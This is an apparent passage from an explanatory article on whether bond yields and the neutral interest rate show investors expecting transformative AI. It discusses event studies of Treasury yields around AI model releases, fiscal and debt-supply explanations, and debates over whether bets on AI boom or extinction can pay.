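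If people expect the whole ten years of growth from the beginning, inflation falls by about as much, but they also want to spend some of their future income immediately, and the central bank raises its rate by about 0.5 points. Lower inflation alone would have led it to cut the rate by 0.75 points, so the neutral rate must have risen by roughly 1.25 points. That is close to the one-for-one relationship in the worked example by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish. The model leaves out investment. It also cannot settle the argument about inequality, because everyone in it benefits from the same productivity growth.

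Fed governor Chris Waller suggested that people might be slow to change their spending habits, or unable to borrow against future income. When the Chicago Fed economists added both features, the direction of the result stayed the same. They acknowledge that it could change if many people have most of their wealth in assets they can't easily spend, such as houses.

John Williams, the president of the New York Fed, also said in *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking* (2026) that a lasting increase in productivity growth raises real interest rates in the long run, though the rise may take years if people are slow to notice. But Lenzu expects a one-time improvement to raise the neutral rate only until the economy has caught up with its new level of productivity. Cook also thought the neutral rate might already be higher than before the pandemic because of AI investment,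 but could fall again once the productivity gains arrive.

By late 2026, there was stronger evidence that AI was increasing demand than that it was reducing costs. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found sharply higher investment in data centers and rising prices for inputs such as memory chips. They found only small effects on overall productivity, and thought the recent improvement in productivity growth probably had causes that predated generative AI. In the St. Louis Fed's *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, the bank's president agreed that the demand pressures were real and the productivity data inconclusive. He added that the Fed's policy rate, after inflation, was below its estimate of the long-run neutral rate.

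Warsh has become more cautious in public. On 16 November, he said that AI could keep growth substantially above its long-run average, but warned of job losses and a possible fall in the stock market, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. Fed chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* (2026). He didn't comment on the next interest rate decision. Many of his colleagues had signaled support for further rate increases, including one in December, after inflation accelerated in October.

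Warsh's optimism about growth is a reason to expect a higher neutral rate. In his August speech, he contrasted the years around the 2008 financial crisis, when economists worried about too much saving and too few good investments, with the money now pouring into AI. If he is right, the balance between saving and investment has shifted toward higher rates, even if AI eventually lowers inflation.

How quickly rates rise depends on when people recognize that growth has changed. Williams showed that forecasters took several years to fully recognize the productivity slowdown of the 1970s and the acceleration of the 1990s. In his simulations, real rates rise immediately if people notice a change at once, and gradually if they learn about it from the productivity data.

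## What bond prices can reveal about expectations of AI

Even if an AI boom would raise real interest rates, low rates show that investors don't expect one only if people who do expect it have a reason to act in ways that push rates up. Millions of people could raise rates by saving less because they expect to be rich or dead, or a few well-informed traders could do so by selling long-term bonds to bet that rates will rise. Markets usually come to reflect little-known facts through such bets, but critics of the argument think this doesn't happen with transformative AI.

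### Whether a bet on transformative AI can pay

Traders bet because they want more money later. If AI kills everyone, nobody collects, and if it makes everyone extremely rich, the winnings hardly matter. An asset that pays $100 the day after transformative AI arrives would therefore give its final owner nothing of value. Nobody should want to buy it the day before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day, back to the present. A trader who is sure that AI is coming might just take longer vacations instead. Rates would then rise only once millions of savers changed their habits, so they would reflect the views of well-off households more than those of the best-informed investors.

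Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for arguing that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, made a version of this objection about extinction. He argued that market prices can reflect an event in advance because traders who see it coming profit once everyone else agrees that it happened. After extinction by AI, nobody would be left to agree or to collect, and a fund manager who bet on it would be fired if it didn't happen. Yudkowsky therefore thinks low rates show only that traders don't expect most people to start believing in imminent doom over the next few years.

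He also doubted that anyone could predict how interest rates would respond to such a strange event. During the pandemic, share prices crashed, then rose even more steeply after the Federal Reserve intervened, and high inflation followed. Someone who had foreseen the pandemic could still have lost money betting on rates.

Chow and colleagues reply that rates can rise before AI arrives, as other investors change their minds. If long-term real rates rose by three percentage points, a fund holding long-term inflation-linked bonds would lose about 60% of its value, and anyone who had bet against it would make a large profit. They add that to expect AI to destroy humanity before prices adjust, someone must hold a specific theory of how AI will develop and be very skeptical of markets.

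The bet's appeal depends on whether other investors come to share the trader's view in time. Even a trader who has no doubts about AI has little incentive to bet if they put the chance of that at 10%, because they can expect to gain only about 6%, possibly after years of waiting.

Their other answer, borrowing now, avoids this problem, but few people can borrow on a large scale. Banks rarely make unsecured loans that come due in 15 or 20 years, and a mortgage is the closest most households can get. Pension funds hold long-term bonds to pay future pensions, and they can't easily plan on the world ending before those pensions are due. Halperin follows his own advice in a small way. He told Benzell and Fradkin that he puts only enough into his retirement account to get his employer's matching contribution.

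In the same interview, Halperin gave two answers about whose beliefs set interest rates. He first named the marginal trader, who is likely to be well informed. He then said that prices reflect something like an average of everyone's beliefs, weighted by wealth. The second answer fits the theory of saving better, but it somewhat weakens the case for trusting the market, because a small group that understands AI unusually well will barely affect the average.

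The objection is strongest for sudden extinction and much weaker for a boom, because money doesn't become worthless on the day a boom starts. With sigma at 1, an extra dollar is still worth 77% as much after a year of 30% growth and 46% as much after three years, so a trader whose bet paid off in the first year would be glad to have the money. Companies that saw a boom coming would also borrow to build data centers and factories, which would raise rates even if nobody bet on them. Low rates are therefore better evidence against a gradual boom than against sudden extinction, although Chow and colleagues treat the two outcomes alike.

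### How yields move when new AI models come out

Andrews and Farboodi avoid some of these problems by looking at changes in bond yields instead of their level. If investors take transformative AI seriously, news about it should move yields. The July 2026 version of their paper is an event study, a test of how prices move in a window around a piece of news. It covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

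Yields on both ordinary and inflation-linked Treasury bonds fell. The average decline was more than 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities, and yields were still lower six weeks after the release.

Many other things moved bond prices in those years, so Andrews and Farboodi checked whether the declines could be a coincidence. They drew 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates per year as the real releases, and counted how often these produced a change as extreme as the real one. The table gives the p-values. A value of 0.04 means a change this extreme would occur about 4% of the time if releases had no effect.

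| Maturity | Ordinary bonds, 15 trading days either side | Ordinary bonds, 30 days either side | Inflation-linked bonds, 15 days | Inflation-linked bonds, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 5 years | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 10 years | under 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 20 years | under 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 30 years | 0.01 | 0.10 | no data | no data |

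The evidence is clearest for bonds of five years or more and for the shorter window. Testing many maturities makes a chance result more likely. After correcting for this, the p-value is 0.04 for the shorter window and 0.13 for the longer one. A second test, which keeps the release dates fixed and shifts the yield data forward and backward in time, gives weaker results, with p-values of 0.08 and 0.15.

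Most of the decline starts 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Outside experts had early access to some of the models, so news could have leaked, but yields could also have started falling early for reasons unrelated to AI. Andrews and Farboodi found similar declines after dropping any one release, which matters because GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. They also still estimated declines after controlling for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news.

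They then split the releases using Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts. For 17 releases, the typical forecast for the arrival of general AI moved closer around the release date, and for the other 13 it moved further away. Yields fell by a statistically significant amount only in the first group. In that group, yields on ordinary bonds fell by similar amounts across maturities, though somewhat more in the middle, and yields on inflation-linked bonds fell most at short maturities.

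Disappointing news about AI didn't raise yields, though it should have if good news lowers them. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even the disappointing releases were good news in another sense. On a separate Metaculus question, about human-level AI by 2040, the average probability rose by 0.5 percentage points around the disappointing releases and 1.3 points around the others. But nearly all of that movement came in 2022 and 2023, before the forecasts got close to 100%.

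The 2025 version, which covered releases in 2023 and 2024, found that long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI* reported a fall of more than 10 basis points through 15 trading days. The 2026 version finds the same direction in a much larger sample but interprets it more cautiously. The 2025 abstract used a simple model to read the declines as lower expected growth, a smaller chance of extreme outcomes, or both. The 2026 version presents that model as one explanation among several.

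### Why good news about AI might lower yields

If Chow, Halperin and Mazlish are right about how AI affects rates, the most direct reading is that each release made investors less hopeful about growth or less worried about extinction. In the simple model, the average release cut expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to about 1.5 points of growth or 3 points of yearly risk. These totals are hard to believe. It would be strange for investors to stop expecting most of the usual growth during three years of rapid AI progress. Andrews and Farboodi call the effects surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible.

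Bond prices can also rule out the idea that investors changed their minds only about extinction. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-linked bonds equally worthless, so a change in that risk alone should not change the ratio of their prices. Around the releases, the ratio moved for bonds with maturities of nine years or more. The direction suggests investors also came to expect lower long-run inflation.

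Another possibility is that investors expect the gains to go to other people. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reports a model by Caleb Maresca in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero. As Andrews and Farboodi explain it, AI shifts wealth toward people who own risky assets such as shares, while the people whose saving sets bond prices may end up consuming less. If Maresca is right, low rates could accompany very rapid growth, although 11% is well below the 30% in the original argument.

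Some evidence fits this explanation. Building on the earlier version of the event study, Daniel Björkegren found that yields fall when companies release closed models but rise when they release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This would make sense if investors think open models spread the gains more widely. A related possibility is that AI enriches people who save most of their income, which would also lower yields. Precautionary saving looks less likely, since uncertainty about growth played little role in Andrews and Farboodi's model.

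*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron, offers a more optimistic explanation. Government bonds are ultimately backed by future budget surpluses, not counting interest payments. Faster growth raises tax revenue more than spending, because much federal spending depends on the number of old people or on annual votes in Congress. According to official budget estimates, if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points lower each year for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion in mandatory spending. Faster growth from AI would have the opposite effect, so anyone who owns Treasury bonds is in effect betting on AI.

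By their estimate, an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly productivity growth would make US government debt worth $1.3 trillion more, or about 4%. Yields on ordinary Treasury bonds would fall by 70 basis points according to the main text of the post, and by 101 according to its fine print. Around 17 AI releases, the 10-year yield fell by 6.6 basis points over three days and 9 over fifteen. On either estimate, only about a hundredth of a percentage point of extra growth per release would explain these declines, which is much easier to believe than the large drop in expected growth in the simple model.

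The estimate already assumes that real rates eventually rise one for one with growth, the effect that led Sumner to give up his hope that AI would solve the debt problem. The government still gains because revenue grows faster than spending. But Congress might give the gain away, as it did when tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s. The estimate's starting point is also doubtful, because the government's projected surpluses over the next 30 years have a present value of minus $12.5 trillion. The entire value of the debt therefore depends on a fiscal correction after 2055 that nobody has planned.

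Other evidence counts against the budget explanation. If AI made US debt safer, insurance against a US government default should get cheaper around AI releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in its price. The budget explanation also doesn't explain why estimates of the neutral rate fall around the releases, because it works through expected inflation and the extra yield or discount that investors attach to Treasury bonds.

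### What has pushed the neutral rate up

*Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) examines why many estimates of the US neutral rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. It uses four models that estimate the neutral rate daily from the prices of inflation-linked bonds. The models remove the extra return investors want for holding long-term bonds to estimate the short-term real rate they expect five to ten years ahead.

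Christensen and Rudebusch then added up the changes within three-day windows around 52 pieces of budget news, 26 AI release dates and the Fed's policy meetings. The table shows the average change across the four models, from each estimate's low point in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025.

| Days counted | Change in the neutral rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All days | +1.16 |
| Around budget news | +0.23 |
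| Around AI releases | −0.28 |
| Around Fed meetings | −0.23 |

Budget news accounts for about a fifth of the rise, and even that may be too high because Christensen and Rudebusch chose a generous list of events. AI releases and Fed meetings lowered the estimates. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle and suggest looking at global causes, such as barriers to trade and investment, since neutral rates seem to have risen in many countries.

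The timing also makes AI an unlikely main cause. Most of the rise happened between 2021 and 2023, and few investors were thinking about AI before ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. But the method looks at release days, so it would miss beliefs that changed gradually through company earnings reports or personal experience with AI.

The agreement with Andrews and Farboodi is weaker evidence than it looks because both studies use nearly the same release dates. Christensen and Rudebusch use a shorter window, arguing that windows of 31 or 61 trading days pick up too much unrelated news and that investors have a strong incentive to react quickly. Finding declines within three days makes it less likely that slow-moving economic news explains the result, though most of the effects on the neutral rate are only borderline significant.

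### Why higher yields alone don't point to AI

At the end of 2022, the US 10-year and 30-year real rates were both 1.6%. Halperin put them at about 1.8% and 2.6% in the interview with Benzell and Fradkin, and by 31 March 2026 the 30-year rate was 2.75%. He told Mercatus Center that growth then was still an ordinary 2% or 3%. Long-term Treasury yields were at multiyear highs by early September, according to MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026).

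A 30-year rate is roughly the average of the rates investors expect over the whole period, plus whatever extra they charge for locking up their money. If the first ten years average 1.8% and all thirty average 2.6%, the last twenty must average about 3%, up from 1.6% at the end of 2022. So nearly all of the increase is in those later years. This pattern is weak evidence for AI timelines of less than ten years, which should have raised the 10-year rate as well, but it could fit a boom that starts in the late 2030s.

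But long-term bonds can also become cheaper because there are more of them. *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates* (De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls, 2026) describes how borrowing for data centers adds to the supply of long-term debt that investors must absorb. Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) quotes an investor's estimate that AI spending was $750 billion to $850 billion a year. The added debt could raise yields even if every bond investor expected AI to disappoint. AI would then have caused the rise, but we couldn't infer from it whether investors expect explosive growth.

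MSCI doubts that AI debt explains much of the increase. As AI companies have borrowed more, investors have started to charge many of them a larger premium over Treasury bonds, so their debt competes less directly with Treasuries.

The government's finances are another possible reason for higher yields. Lustig (2026), in *America's Risky Debt*, argues that investors now pay a smaller premium for the safety of Treasury bonds than they used to. NBER's *US Treasury Bonds and Trade Policy Uncertainty* describes research that splits Treasury yields into a risk-free rate, a charge for default risk and a discount for the bonds' safety and convenience, typically 10 to 40 basis points. If that discount shrinks, yields rise even if expectations about growth and AI stay the same.

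A much larger rise in real rates would be harder to explain away. Halperin told Benzell and Fradkin that a rise of another percentage point would surprise and interest him, and that a real rate above 6% might plausibly mean explosive growth was coming. He would want to see rates at several maturities before drawing conclusions.

Halperin's own forecast is bolder than the one bond prices appear to imply. He gives a 10% to 15% chance that things get "really crazy" before 2030, and a 50% to 80% chance of transformative AI between 2035 and 2050. In the 2023 model, roughly that timeline adds three percentage points to the 30-year rate. He bases his forecast mostly on other evidence, such as how quickly AI systems are learning to do longer software tasks, and uses interest rates as a sanity check.
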